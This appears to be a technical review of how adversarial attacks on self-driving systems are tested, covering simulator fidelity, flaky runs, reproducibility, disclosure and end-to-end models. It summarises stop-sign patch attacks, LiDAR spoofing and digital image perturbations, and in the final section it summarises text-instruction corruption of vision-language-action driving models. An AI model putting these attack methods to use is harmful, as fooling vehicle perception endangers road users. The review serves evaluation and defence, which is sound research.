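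In a hardware-in-the-loop test, a physical part of the car, usually its computer, receives simulated input. Some laboratories also include the camera, with its lens and processing, by pointing it at a screen. But a screen gives off its own light, whereas a printed sign only reflects the light that falls on it and so darkens in shade.

A simulator normally takes a patch straight from its image file, so the colours never pass through a printer. MetAdv draws the pattern in a more elaborate way than most platforms. According to Liu and colleagues, it uses one graphics program for the attacker's camouflage and CARLA's own for everything else. The camouflage program can calculate how changing each colour would affect the model under attack, which helps the attacker design the pattern, but it doesn't show how the pattern would look once printed.

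Simulations of laser attacks leave out most of the attack itself, because testers usually write the expected effect directly into the sensor data. Shen and colleagues describe one study that represented a laser attack on LiDAR as a maximum number of false points, and another that added the flare from a light beam to digital images. These models are based on physical experiments or earlier publications. Testers can use them to see how a planner responds to 60 false points, for example, but not whether an attacker could keep a laser on the sensor of a moving car long enough to create them.

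### The PASS fidelity check

Shen and colleagues compared real vehicles with simulation when they designed the PASS platform. Simulation was better on cost, safety, flexibility, speed and reproducibility, and real vehicles were better only on fidelity. The team therefore chose a hybrid centred on simulation, with real vehicles used mainly to improve the simulator. They would run an attack on a real vehicle only in exceptional cases, where the scene is easy to set up and safe.

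They then checked whether the simulator was realistic enough. They printed a ShapeShifter stop sign, fixed it over a portable sign on a reserved dead-end road, and drove towards it at 10 mph from 300 feet (91 metres) away. An iPhone 11 on the windshield filmed the approach. They recorded 20 drives with the sign in different positions, and one drive on a similar simulated road. They ran the detector on every frame and compared how its confidence in the stop sign rose and fell in the real and simulated drives.

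The correlation between the simulated drive and the real ones averaged 0.75 and ranged from 0.62 to 0.80. Shen and colleagues conclude that the simulator is realistic enough to evaluate attacks of this type.

The printed sign became easier and harder to detect at roughly the same points on the approach as the simulated one. But the team didn't run the tracker, planner or brakes on the real footage, so the result doesn't show that a real car would have driven like the simulated car.

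Correlation also ignores a constant difference between two series. If the detector's confidence were always 0.1 higher in the simulator than on the road, the correlation would be 1. But the stack in PASS accepts only detections with a confidence of at least 0.3, so a frame that scored 0.35 in the simulator and 0.25 on the road would count as a detection only in the simulator.

Some of the agreement is probably unrelated to the attack, because a detector's confidence changes as the car approaches any stop sign and the sign appears larger. Shen and colleagues do not report the correlation between the simulated drive and a real drive past a clean sign. If it were also about 0.7, the check would provide very little evidence about the patch.

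The correlation also gives every frame equal weight. At 10 mph the approach takes about 20 seconds, or about 400 frames at the comparison's rate of 20 frames a second. About 40 of those frames, recorded between roughly 12 and 3 metres from the sign, determine whether the tracker drops the sign in time. One extra detection among those 40 could restart the tracker's count and let the car stop as it should, but it would hardly change a correlation over 400 frames.

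The check covered only 10 mph, the one speed at which ShapeShifter made the simulated car cross the line. There is no matching road footage for ShapeShifter's failures at 15 to 30 mph.

The existing recordings could support a better test without risk. For each of the 20 real drives, the team could look up the detector's output at every distance from the sign, feed it to the simulated car in place of the simulated detections, and record whether the car crossed the line. If the car crossed the line with nearly all the real recordings, as it did with the simulated sign, the real and simulated detections would agree on the result that matters. If it crossed with only five, the simulated detections would have made the attack look more effective than it was, despite a correlation of 0.75.

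Shen and colleagues also report a smaller comparison that avoids some of these problems. They placed the simulated ShapeShifter sign at the 15 combinations of distance and angle that its designers had used in the physical world. The attack succeeded at 12 of them in the simulator and at 11 in the original experiment, and the results differed only at 25 feet straight ahead. This comparison uses hits and misses instead of trends, but it can't show how long a run of misses would last in a moving car because the positions were fixed.

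### Should a practical attack survive a change of environment?

Besides the correlation, Shen and colleagues had two other reasons for accepting simulation. They expected simulators to keep improving, and they argued that a simulator is simply another environment, which a practical attack or defence should be able to handle.

Simulators have improved since 2022, but those improvements don't validate results from older ones. More realistic images don't guarantee more realistic results either. Lambertenghi and colleagues point out in their survey that better images may not change how the car drives, while a small timing error can reverse a test's result when the car is close to its last chance to brake.

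The argument about environments is stronger, at least for attacks that succeed. *Beyond Crash* (2026) reports an attack called JackZebra, which switches between patches to steer a car left, straight on or right. In the physical tests, the car was programmed to go straight throughout, but the attack made it follow the full sequence of turns in both environments, despite varying light and camera noise. Its designers had varied brightness, contrast, size and blur while optimising the patches, which probably helped. Since attackers can design patches that cope with some changes in conditions, it is reasonable to expect this of a practical attack. However, the physical tests displayed the patches on a phone screen, so they don't show that printed versions would work.

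An attack's failure in simulation is much weaker evidence about the road than its success. An attacker needs a patch to work on one street, whether or not it works in the CARLA simulator. Wong and colleagues' patch made a driving program stop in CARLA only after they adjusted the patch for the simulator's lighting. Anyone who tested only the unadjusted version would have called it harmless, although it failed because of a mismatch with the simulator.

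This matters for PASS because most of the stop-sign attacks it tested failed. Its finding that RP2 never made the car cross the line depends on the simulated patch being about as effective as a printed one at every distance. The argument that practical attacks should adapt doesn't establish that. The argument applies better to defences, since a car takes its defences everywhere it goes. Designers should want to know if a defence stops working when the light or the road surface changes, even in a simulator.

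### Rebuilding a real street

Newer test environments are built from footage of real places to narrow the gap. Many use 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a very large number of soft, coloured blobs. Software fits the blobs to photographs and can then draw the scene from positions where no photograph was taken.

*AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026) uses this technique to test patches. It reconstructs a scene from photographs, attaches a fixed patch to an object in the scene, and renders the object from many distances and angles. It defines the patch's operational envelope as the set of conditions in which the patch fools the model.

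AdvScene checks its method against photographs of physical patches in seven real scenes. On the paper's overall measure, its attack success rates agreed with those from the photographs at 99.30 percent, compared with 93.54 percent for the usual shortcut of pasting a stretched or tilted copy of the patch onto an image.

The shortcut made a serious error despite its respectable overall score. When the camera was close to the object and at a sharp angle to it, the shortcut predicted that the patch would usually work, but the physical patch almost never did. A car has this view of a roadside sign in the last few metres before passing it. An overall agreement score can therefore be high even if the test is wrong for an important part of the approach, and the same caution applies to AdvScene's own 99.30 percent.

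AdvScene covers mostly static scenes and scores a model's output on separate images, so it is still a component test. But testers could use its results in a system-level test. They could use the attack's success rate at each point along a car's path to decide which detections to drop in a driving simulator, as Wang and colleagues did with rates from filmed signs. Reconstruction would let testers cover far more positions than they could film.

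*HUGSIM* (2024) uses Gaussian splatting in a closed loop. After each command from the driving system, it moves the car and the other road users, then renders the next camera images to match. It includes over 400 scenarios based on more than 70 recorded sequences from four public datasets.

A car in a closed-loop test may leave the path along which the original cameras travelled, and the simulator must then generate views that no camera recorded. In *RiskStage*, Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026) report the image quality of their own reconstruction method as a peak signal-to-noise ratio, a standard measure on which higher is better. It was 34.1 decibels for the original camera positions and 23.1 for new ones, which means the squared error per pixel was roughly 12 times as large at the new positions. A successful steering attack would push the car off the recorded path, where the images are least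 accurate. Xie and colleagues also trained their reconstruction model on images only 518 pixels wide, in which a distant stop sign would be a few pixels across. That resolution may be enough to show a vehicle cutting in, but not the details of a printed patch.

RiskStage, built for cut-in scenarios, adds a vehicle on a collision course to a reconstructed scene and keeps the scenario only if the car under test could still avoid a crash. Each scenario takes an average of 112 seconds to compute on one graphics card, less than a tenth of the time two earlier video-generating methods needed. In open-loop tests, three end-to-end models planned paths that led to a collision within three seconds in 19.1 to 21.4 percent of these scenarios, compared with 1.7 to 2.2 percent of the original scenes.

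Xie and colleagues further trained the models on different mixtures of ordinary and dangerous scenes. In the open-loop test on dangerous scenes, all three models had the fewest collisions after training on dangerous scenes alone. In HUGSIM's closed loop, they scored best when only a quarter or a half of the training scenes were dangerous. The closed-loop comparison used only ten scenarios, so the exact proportions are uncertain. But different versions of the same model did best in the two tests even though both used realistic images, so realistic images don't make an open-loop test a substitute for a closed-loop one.

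*Driving in Corner Case* generates its images instead of reconstructing a real place. A traffic simulator supplies the positions of the road, the lanes and the other vehicles. An image generator trained on real driving footage turns these positions into camera views, using its previous image to keep the street consistent. The driving model plans a path from these views, the simulator moves the car, and the cycle repeats.

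The cycle runs only twice a second, so a car at 30 mph moves 6.7 metres between images, ten times as far as with a camera recording 20 frames a second. A test of a tracker that counts missed frames would mean little at that rate. The generator's inputs also don't include the exact pattern on a sign's surface, so a patch's pixels can change from one image to the next. The platform is therefore suited to testing hostile traffic, but not patches.

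### Attacks on small cars

A test on a physical car can still use attacks carried out in software. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* tested five kinds of attack on two small research vehicles that followed a marked road at 1 to 2 metres per second. Each run lasted 13 seconds, and the attack began after five seconds. Four of the attacks were carried out in the car's software. Two changed the pixels after the camera had captured them, one altered data passing between programs, and one delayed or dropped frames. Only the fifth, which used a projector to cast false lane lines onto the road, had to work through real light and a real lens.

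The small cars did show the effects of real computing limits, which a simulator may leave out. One of the pixel attacks disturbed the steering and also slowed the car's processing. But the slowdown occurred because the attack was calculating its changes on the car's computer during the drive. An attacker who prints a patch calculates it beforehand, so the car's computer would have no extra work.

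Scale also changes the timing of a test. Suppose a car and all the distances on its track are one-tenth of full size, and the car brakes at the same rate as a full-size one. Stopping distance grows with the square of speed, so to stop in a tenth of the distance, the small car must drive at 1/√10, or about a third, of the full-size speed. A speed of 30 mph becomes 9.5 mph, and the 1 to 2 metres per second in these tests corresponds to about 7 to 14 mph on a full-size road.

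Everything then happens about three times as fast as on a real road. A tracker that remembers a missing sign for two seconds in a full-size car should remember it for only 0.6 seconds in the small car. If testers leave the setting at two seconds, hiding attacks will look harder than they would be at full size.

Lambertenghi and colleagues surveyed 235 studies and found only one that examined whether small cars can stand in for large ones.

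### Do simulated and real drives agree?

*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) compared physical and simulated driving, using a small car with a camera and a depth sensor and a simulated copy of the car and its indoor tracks. In some tests, an end-to-end network drove by camera. In others, a modular stack detected obstacles with the depth sensor. A run failed if the car hit an obstacle or left the road.

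They also combined simulation and reality in two ways. In vehicle-in-the-loop tests, the real car drove around the room while its software received only simulated sensor data. In mixed-reality tests, the software received the real sensor data with virtual obstacles added. The table gives the number of failed runs in each case.

| Test | Real car and sensors | Full simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Real car, virtual obstacles |
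|---|---|---|---|---|
| End-to-end, easy obstacles | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, hard obstacles | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 |
| Modular, easy obstacles | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Modular, hard obstacles | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| Modular, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 0 of 3 |

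The real and simulated cars failed in different tests. All seven real failures came from tests that the simulated car always passed, and all five simulated failures came from a test that the real car always passed. Their results matched only in the three tests where neither car failed. Comparing only the totals would make the simulator look more accurate than it was, because the overall failure rates were fairly close: 7 of 29 runs (24 percent) for the real car and 5 of 29 (17 percent) for the simulated one.

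For the end-to-end network, the simulator produced a false alarm in one test and false confidence in another, so testers couldn't correct its results by assuming they always err in the same direction.

Most of the disagreement came from what the sensors picked up. When the team gave the modular stack the true positions of the hard obstacles, it completed all eight runs both in simulation and on the real track. This is a problem for simulated tests of patches, because patches work by changing what the sensors pick up.

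The simulated car also moved differently from the real one. Its left turns were tighter, with a radius 0.81 metres shorter than the real car's 1.79 metres, and it stopped in about 12 percent less distance. In a full-size car's 15-metre emergency stop, an error of that proportion would be almost 2 metres, which could determine whether the car crosses a stop line.

Mixed reality gave the same number of failures as the real car in all six tests, and no other method matched nearly as well. The samples were small and came from one small car in two rooms, so a match such as 4 out of 8 in both could be partly luck.

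Evidence from virtual obstacles doesn't justify adding virtual patches to real camera images, because a patch depends on exact colours and on lying flat against the sign, while an obstacle only needs to be in about the right place with about the right shape. Even the virtual obstacles didn't line up perfectly. When two of them were 1.6 metres from the car, the real and virtual outlines overlapped across only 29 percent of the total area they covered. For a patch test, it would make more sense to print the patch and simulate the hazard, such as a truck coming along the cross street.

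*Mind the Gap!* (2021), an earlier comparison of a small car with its simulated copy, also found important differences. But it identified some tests that developers could safely run in simulation alone, either because the results carried over to the real car or because the driving model's uncertainty in the simulator helped predict what the real car would do.

Neither comparison involved an attack or a full-size car. In the wider literature, 132 of the 235 surveyed studies directly compared simulation with reality in some way, but most compared images, detections or paths. Only eight reported how often a system passed or failed, or how often a person had to take over.

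Regulators ask for more, though not for resistance to attacks. According to Lambertenghi and colleagues' survey, guidelines from UNECE, the United Nations body that oversees vehicle rules, recommend comparing virtual tests with physical ones and justifying any conclusion that goes beyond the conditions compared. Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars, also requires physical checks of virtual tests, but its procedure allows the simulated car to have idealised perception, so these tests can't show whether an adversarial patch would stop a car from detecting a stop sign.

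Lambertenghi and colleagues call for paired runs, in which the same system faces the same scenario in simulation and in reality, and for a count of all four combinations of pass and fail. For attacks, the most important count is of pairs in which the simulated car stopped and the real one did not. To estimate it, testers have to repeat on a real car some of the attacks that failed in simulation, especially those in which the simulated car only just stopped in time. A hybrid platform that uses its real vehicles only to confirm attacks that succeeded in simulation would never find these cases. Stop signs are a good place to start, because a car that crosses the stop line on an empty, closed road endangers nobody.

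## Can another laboratory obtain the same result?

Shen and colleagues built PASS around a simulator partly because they expected simulated tests to be easier to reproduce than road tests. "Reproduce" can refer to three different checks, which need separate names:

- Repeating a run means running the same test again on the same setup.
- Reproducing a study means obtaining its figures in another laboratory, from the original code and data or from a rebuilt copy.
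- Replicating a finding means reaching the same conclusion with a different driving stack, simulator or car.

A result can be repeatable on one driving stack without carrying over to another. For example, a simulated car might stop in all ten runs on one computer, yet cross the stop line when tested with a stack whose tracker has a shorter memory.

### Why the same simulated run can end differently

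A simulation is deterministic if the same starting conditions always produce the same drive. Software engineers call a test flaky if its result changes between identical runs.

CARLA and SVL run on game engines, which move the simulated world forward in small time steps. Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues explain in *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021) that games often use the duration of the last frame as the length of the next step, so a busy computer takes longer steps, which changes the calculated motion. Suppose a simulator treats a car's speed as constant within each step, and the car brakes as hard as it can from 30 mph. Steps of 0.05 seconds add 34 centimetres to its true stopping distance of 15 metres, and steps of 0.1 seconds add 67. Testers can remove this source of variation by fixing the step length.

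The order in which messages arrive can also change the result. In Apollo and Autoware, each module runs at its own pace, and the planner uses the latest message from each of the others. In *DeFT*, Huai, Chen and colleagues (2026) confirmed with the developers of both stacks that the planner always gives the same output for the same input. But if a message arrives a few milliseconds late, the planner may use the previous one. With a camera recording 20 frames a second, its information is then 50 milliseconds older, and a car at 30 mph travels about 0.7 metres in that time. A car close to its last possible braking point could therefore stop in time in one run and overrun the stop line in the next.

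Rounding can have a similar effect, because computers keep a limited number of digits. If a computer kept only three digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 twice would leave 1.00, but adding the two 0.004s together first would give 1.01. The error is the same every time if the order is the same. A graphics processor does many calculations at once and may combine the results in a different order each time, so a detector's confidence score can vary in its last digits. This affects detection only when the score is very close to the threshold.

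Some randomness is deliberate, such as traffic that changes lanes at unpredictable moments. Testers can control it by fixing the seed, the number from which a program generates its random choices. The controlling software may also behave randomly. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) includes a system that can produce different actions from the same instruction and starting conditions.

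In a closed loop, small differences can grow. A car a few centimetres further along receives a slightly different image, so it may brake or steer differently, which changes the next image too.

### How often results change

Chance and colleagues measured the variation between runs in CARLA. They ran each of six tests 1,000 times with a fixed time step, with vehicles and pedestrians following fixed routes near a T-junction, and compared their positions across runs. The largest standard deviation, 59 centimetres, came from a test in which a car hit a pedestrian. In the tests with vehicles, the variation stayed within the team's 1-centimetre limit only before any collision and while the computer used no more than about 75 percent of its capacity.

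Large differences can also be rare. In an early trial, 997 of 1,000 runs were practically identical, and three were off by more than about 10 centimetres. A laboratory that ran that test ten times would have had only a 3 percent chance of seeing such a difference.

The vehicles in that study had no detector or planner that could react to small differences. In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin tested a complete driving model, TransFuser++, ten times on each of the 220 Bench2Drive routes in CARLA. They counted a route as flaky if the number of violations of any rule changed between runs. They found that 96 routes (43.6 percent) were flaky, and 46 of those produced at least three different results.

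In some runs of one motorway route, another vehicle cut in ahead of the car and caused a severe collision that ended the drive. In other runs, that vehicle moved across while still behind the car, and the collision was mild enough for the car to finish the route. On 217 of the 220 routes, the runs diverged within the first three observations, which suggests that the cause is how CARLA sets up a scenario. A simpler simulator, MetaDrive, produced only 3 flaky scenarios out of 1,000, but that test used different roads and a different driving program.

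These tests involved no attacks. If researchers drove each CARLA route only once with a patch and once without it, they could easily mistake ordinary variation between runs for an effect of the patch.

The number of stop-sign violations never varied on any route. This is only weak evidence that the results of stop-sign attacks would be repeatable, because a car that stops at every clean sign with room to spare will still do so despite small differences in timing. A patch that hides the sign until the last possible braking point removes that margin, so the same differences could change the result.

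Huai and colleagues found similar instability in Apollo. They reran 658 simulated scenarios in which the car had collided, nine times each. Each round reproduced between 86 and 91 percent of the collisions, but only 471 (72 percent) happened every time. An earlier study that ran Apollo in SVL, *Efficient and Effective Generation of Test Cases for Pedestrian Detection* (2021), also reports that many failures were not fully reproducible, and attributes this mainly to Apollo.

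*Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) reports that 1 to 5 percent of its tests were flaky, depending on the definition of failure, and leaves them out of its dataset. Attack researchers should keep such tests, because a result that varies between runs may mean that the car can barely handle the scenario.

Flaky results can also misdirect programs that search for dangerous scenarios, as Amini, Naseri and Nejati (2023) found in *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*. These programs use each result to choose the next test. Anyone who optimises a patch through repeated simulated drives faces the same problem, because a lucky run can make a useless change look like an improvement.

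### How many researchers release their code

For their 2022 survey, Shen and colleagues searched for the code behind each paper. They found it for 7 of the 34 papers from security conferences (20.6 percent), compared with more than half of those from computer vision and machine learning conferences. Only one of the 12 security papers on sensor attacks had public code. The survey mainly covers papers from 2017 to 2021, so these figures may not describe current practice.

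Security researchers do not seem especially unwilling to share. Half of the security papers on attacks against speech recognition had released code, and those attacks mostly use sound, which is easy to share and test digitally. A laser attack on a LiDAR sensor is harder to share because it needs custom electronics. For attacks like this, Shen and colleagues recommend publishing circuit diagrams, parts lists and detailed procedures. They cite one LiDAR attack whose designers did so, which allowed another group to reproduce and extend it.

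Researchers who ask for unpublished code do not always get it. Huai and colleagues asked several times for the scripts that an earlier study had used to make driving modules run deterministically, but had not received them.

### What happened when researchers rebuilt the sign attacks

A laboratory without an attack's code has to rebuild the attack from its description. The table compares the published frame scores for three stop-sign attacks with the scores of later copies, including the copies Wang and colleagues made for their tests on production cars.

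| Attack | Original paper | 2022 simulations | 2023 simulations | Production-car study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RP2 | 63.5% | 66.4% | 61.0% | 60.5% |
| SIB | 60.5% | Could not rebuild it | Used the designers' sign images | 84.5% |
| FTE | 98.8% | Not tested | No comparable figure | 98.7% |

Each copy of RP2 came within about 3 percentage points of the original. SIB was much less consistent, and the version for the production-car study scored 24 points higher than the original. This is still a discrepancy, even though the attack became stronger. The new pattern may be more closely fitted to the model it was built against, so its failures on cars are weaker evidence about the original SIB.

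These figures make it less likely that the failures on production cars happened because the team had built poor copies. None of the three copies was more than 3 points weaker than the original against the models they were designed for. But the comparison does not measure how well the copies transfer to other models, which the car tests depended on.

A matching score is also weak evidence of how the attack affects driving, because the 2023 team's copy of RP2 came close to the published score only when the camera pointed at the sign.

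### What became of the platforms

A shared platform can save laboratories from rebuilding attacks only if they can obtain it. Shen and colleagues promised in 2022 to make PASS fully open-source, but they say on the project's website that the release is limited to a selected group of collaborators. Other researchers have to request access by email, so they need the team's permission to reproduce the PASS stop-sign results from the original code.

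Liu and colleagues link to a demonstration video of MetAdv but not to any code. The platform uses CARLA 0.9.15, the version in which Osikowicz and colleagues found many flaky routes. Anyone who tests an attack on MetAdv will therefore probably need repeated runs, with and without the attack.

The end of support for SVL has affected work beyond PASS. Huai and colleagues used eight programs that generate dangerous scenarios for Apollo. At least three were originally written for SVL, and the team had to use versions that other researchers had rewritten for Apollo's built-in simulator. The rewriting kept the methods in use, but results from rewritten programs in a different simulator can't confirm the original figures. Apollo's simulator is suited to testing planning, whereas a patch test needs a simulator that produces camera images.

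### Do the findings hold on another stack?

Changing only the simulator can reverse a result. In an example from *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025), a car with the same lane-keeping model reached its destination in three simulators, but its driving failed the test in Donkey and BeamNG and passed in Udacity.

Stop-sign attacks have one partial replication. The 2022 and 2023 simulations used different planning and control software, and in both, the original RP2 and SIB attacks failed to make a car run a stop sign at 25 mph. But the two teams shared members, and both used a tracker with a long memory in their main tests. A test by an independent team using Apollo's shorter tracker memory would be a stronger check.

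The effect of speed found in PASS did not appear in OpenCDA. Both teams published their systems' rules for confirming and dropping a detected sign. Without that information, readers could not trace the difference to those rules.

### Where repeatability costs realism

Many simulators have a stepped mode, in which the simulation pauses until the driving software has processed each frame. This removes much of the variation in message timing, but it also means that slow software does not make the simulated car react late. SlowTrack, the attack that delays a car's computer, would have no effect in such a test unless the tester measured the delay and added it to the simulation.

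Huai and colleagues made the planner's part of a run repeatable by recording the messages between Apollo's modules. Their tool works out which messages the planner used for each decision, then replays them to it. This reproduced 97 percent of the planned paths exactly, compared with about 0.5 percent when the team reran the whole simulation. It also recovered the faulty plan behind all 658 collisions. Engineers can use the tool to learn why a car crashed, but it is an open-loop test of one module, so it can't show how the car would respond to a new patch.

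Fixing the random seed makes a run easier to debug, but then every run has the same traffic. A published list of seeds, one for each run, would let the traffic vary and let other laboratories use the same seeds.

Road tests offer less control. Testers can't reproduce the same sunlight, and a manufacturer can change a production car's software with an update, so a laboratory that buys the same model a year later may be testing a different recognition system.

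### When researchers should withhold details

Some details would help an attacker more than another researcher. In the production-car study, two patches made one model miss a stop sign in every run. Anyone with the pattern and the name of the car could print a copy. The car's owner can't repair the software, and the manufacturer may have to retrain and retest its model before offering a fix.

Wang and colleagues promised to publish their code and data but kept the identities of the cars secret, so no other laboratory can directly check the two successes or find out whether the manufacturer has fixed the weakness. The secrecy gives drivers limited protection, because the team's public list of five models includes all four tested cars.

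There is much less reason to keep attack code secret when the attack has worked only on open models. Attackers can rebuild such attacks from the papers, as several research teams have, so withholding the code mainly slows down people who want to test defences. Permanent secrecy has a drawback even for production cars, because a manufacturer may feel little pressure to fix a weakness that the public will never hear about.

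A reasonable compromise would be to publish the method and results immediately but withhold the printable pattern and the car's name for a fixed period. During that time, the researchers could share both with the manufacturer and with laboratories that agree to keep them confidential.

### What to fix and what to report

Osikowicz and colleagues recommend checking for flakiness before the main experiment by running at least 30 scenarios ten times each. At five minutes a run, this takes at least 25 hours. Scenarios whose results vary then need more runs, and a scenario that gives the same result ten times may still occasionally give a different one.

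To reproduce a test of an attack on a driving stack, another laboratory would need:

- The exact versions of the simulator, driving stack and detector, including the trained model file. CARLA 0.9.15, for example, has a known fault in its collision detection.
- The detector's confidence threshold, the tracker's settings for creating and deleting tracks, the braking rate and any response delay.
- The simulator's time step, whether it waits for the driving software, the random seeds, and the computer's hardware and workload.
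- The attack's code and pattern, the size and material of any printed version, and its score against the model it was built for. Anyone who rebuilds the attack can then check their copy.
- The detector's output for every frame, with the distance to the sign, and not just an average.
- The result of every run with and without the attack, including flaky scenarios and any runs that the researchers excluded.
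- For a real car, the software version and the date, lighting, route and speed of each pass.
- A list of anything the researchers have withheld, with their reasons and a planned release date.

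## Does the argument hold when one neural network does the driving?

In a modular stack, a patch can make the detector miss a stop sign without changing how the car drives, because the tracker still lists the sign from earlier frames and the planner uses that list. An end-to-end driving model has no separate tracker or planner, so a wrong output is a wrong driving decision.

Even so, a wrong output does not always put the car in danger, because the car's inertia, like a tracker, makes brief errors matter much less than lasting ones. Suppose an attack makes the model steer hard enough to accelerate the car sideways at 2 metres per second squared. The car moves sideways 1 centimetre during an error that lasts a tenth of a second, 1 metre during one that lasts a second, and 4 metres during one that lasts two seconds. A car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.6-metre lane has 90 centimetres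 to spare on each side, so the one-second error takes it over the line.

Errors in opposite directions also partly cancel out, so a car that steers right in one frame and left in the next hardly leaves its path. *UniAda* compared five attacks, all meant to push the steering to the right and increase speed, on three models and 14 videos. Against one model, every attack except UniAda's own sometimes pushed the output the wrong way.

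The next camera image still depends on what the car has just done. If the car drifts, the model may steer it back, or may let it drift further if the training recordings contained few views from the edge of a lane. The car also needs room to stop, however its software is organised.

These effects appear only in a closed loop. Testing an end-to-end model on recorded images uses almost all of the driving software, so "component-level" no longer describes the test well. For these models, the important distinction is between open-loop and closed-loop tests.

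### Choosing one path from thousands

Some recent models choose a path from a fixed list instead of generating a new one. In *Off the Rails*, Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026) attacked four planners of this type, three of which have lists of 4,096 to 16,384 candidate paths. The network uses the camera images to score every candidate, and the car follows the one with the highest score.

Suppose the safe path scores 0.52 and a path into the next lane scores 0.49. A change to the image doesn't affect which path the car takes until it shifts the difference by more than 0.03, at which point the car switches to the unsafe path. According to Bouzidi and colleagues, the gap between path scores is often small.

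The team used full knowledge of each model to alter the front camera's image slightly, then scored the chosen paths on NAVSIM, the benchmark in which the surroundings do not react to the car. By the paper's own measure, the attack succeeded every time against all four planners, but the collision rate ranged from 25.8 to 50.7 percent, so roughly half to three-quarters of the successful attacks did not lead to a collision.

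NAVSIM scores each plan over a short period and does not give the model new images after a bad choice. The results therefore show how often an attack can make a model choose an unsafe path, but not how often a car that keeps replanning would crash.

None of the four planners applies a geometric safety check to the chosen path. Two of them predict whether each candidate path would cause a collision, but they do so from the same camera images that the attack has altered. If a planner had a separate check using radar or LiDAR, the attacker would have to fool that too.

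### The same attacks in both kinds of test

Zeng, He and colleagues (2026) provide the most direct comparison of open-loop and closed-loop effects in *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving*. They ran six attacks on SimLingo, a vision-language-action model, first on recorded frames and then on ten Bench2Drive routes in CARLA. All six altered the camera image digitally. FGSM and PGD are standard methods that leave visible noise, while the other four, including the paper's own AFM, are designed to look more natural.

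In the open-loop test, an attack counted as successful if the predicted path hit something, left the road or strayed too far from the lane. In the closed-loop test, the team attacked one frame in ten. Without an attack, SimLingo completed all ten routes with no collisions.

| Attack | Open-loop success, daytime frames | Average share of route completed | Collisions per route | Routes on which the car got stuck |
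|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 95% | 23% | 2.4 | 70% |
| AFM | 87% | 17% | 1.5 | 60% |
| FGSM | 79% | 42% | 2.7 | 70% |
| PerC-AL | 71% | 11% | 1.4 | 50% |
| DiffAttack | 60% | 5% | 0.6 | 70% |
| NCF | 32% | 0% | 0 | 100% |

Open-loop harm did carry over, in that all six attacks badly disrupted the drive, but how the attacks rank depends on the closed-loop measure. Ranking them by collisions gives an order close to the open-loop one (rank correlation 0.83), while using the share of the route the car failed to complete almost reverses that order (−0.83). With only six attacks, chance could explain part of either correlation.

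NCF, which shifts the colours in the image, was the weakest attack on recorded frames but the only one that stopped the car from making any progress. A plausible explanation is that if an altered image makes a stationary car plan to stay where it is, the next image looks almost the same, so the car never gets going. This effect can't show up in a recording of a moving car.

Zeng and colleagues consider a frozen car a minor threat compared with one that leaves the road, which AFM caused most often. How serious a frozen car is depends on the attacker's goal and on where the car stops. NCF would be the best attack in the table for someone who wants to strand a robotaxi.

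The collision counts also need careful interpretation, because a car that drives further has more chances to hit something. FGSM caused the most collisions per route, but it caused the fewest per unit of distance among the five attacks under which the car moved.

AFM took about 6.7 seconds to produce each altered image. With a camera recording 20 frames a second, attacking one frame in ten requires a new image every half second, so the simulation must have paused while AFM produced each one. A real car at 30 mph would travel 90 metres in that time. Zeng and colleagues suggest preparing the patterns in advance and printing them, but their experiments used only digital changes. They also describe no independent emergency braking or other safety layer.

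### When the model explains its driving

Many vision-language-action models write out their reasoning, which gives testers another output to score. Teymoorianfard and colleagues examined whether changes in the reasoning accompany changes in the driving. They corrupted the text instructions to two NVIDIA models, Alpamayo1 and Alpamayo1.5, by changing capitalization, scrambling words and adding stray characters, and left the camera images unchanged.

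The open-loop test used 195 recorded samples. The team tried up to 100 corrupted versions of the text on each sample and counted the attack as successful if any version increased the planned path's average error by more than 1 metre. The attack succeeded on 33.6 percent of samples with Alpamayo1 and 11.5 percent with Alpamayo1.5.

The closed-loop test used 50 clips in the AlpaSim simulator and applied one random corruption each time the model ran. The attack succeeded on 72 percent of clips for Alpamayo1 and 48 percent for Alpamayo1.5, using the excess-deviation measure described earlier and its half-metre threshold.

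These figures do not show that feedback doubled or quadrupled the effect. Searching through 100 versions raises the open-loop rate. For Alpamayo1, successful searches took 18.6 attempts on average, so a single random corruption would probably have worked much less often. But the closed-loop test had a lower threshold and gave the car a whole drive to cross it. The study also gives no success rate for pairs of drives with clean text, so some of the 72 percent could be ordinary variation between runs.

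The attacks affected safety much less than the 72 percent success rate suggests. They succeeded against Alpamayo1 in 36 of the 50 clips, but those successes added only about three or four collisions. Alpamayo1.5 strayed far enough for the attack to count as successful in 24 clips, yet the paper's analysis of the moments before each incident lists no collisions for that model.

The link between the written reasoning and the driving was weak. In the open-loop test, the search changed the overall meaning of Alpamayo1's reasoning in 83.6 percent of samples. In those samples, the collision rate, meaning the share of planned paths that led to a collision, fell by 0.85 percentage points. Successful attacks that targeted the path instead raised the collision rate by 5.8 points. For Alpamayo1.5, changing the overall meaning of the reasoning left the collision rate unchanged, and changing a single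 element, such as the object it named, raised the rate by at most 1.4 points. Attacks that at least doubled the length of the reasoning raised the rate by 5.1 points, but they worked on only about 10 percent of samples. Changing the path raised the rate by 10.7 points.

For these models, a change in the written reasoning is therefore even weaker evidence about driving than a missed detection is in a modular stack. A modular planner has to use the detector's results in some form, whereas Alpamayo's written reasoning can change while its planned path stays nearly the same. Correctly spelled malicious instructions also had little effect, with a path error of 0.84 to 0.88 metres, compared with 0.93 metres for a neutral instruction.

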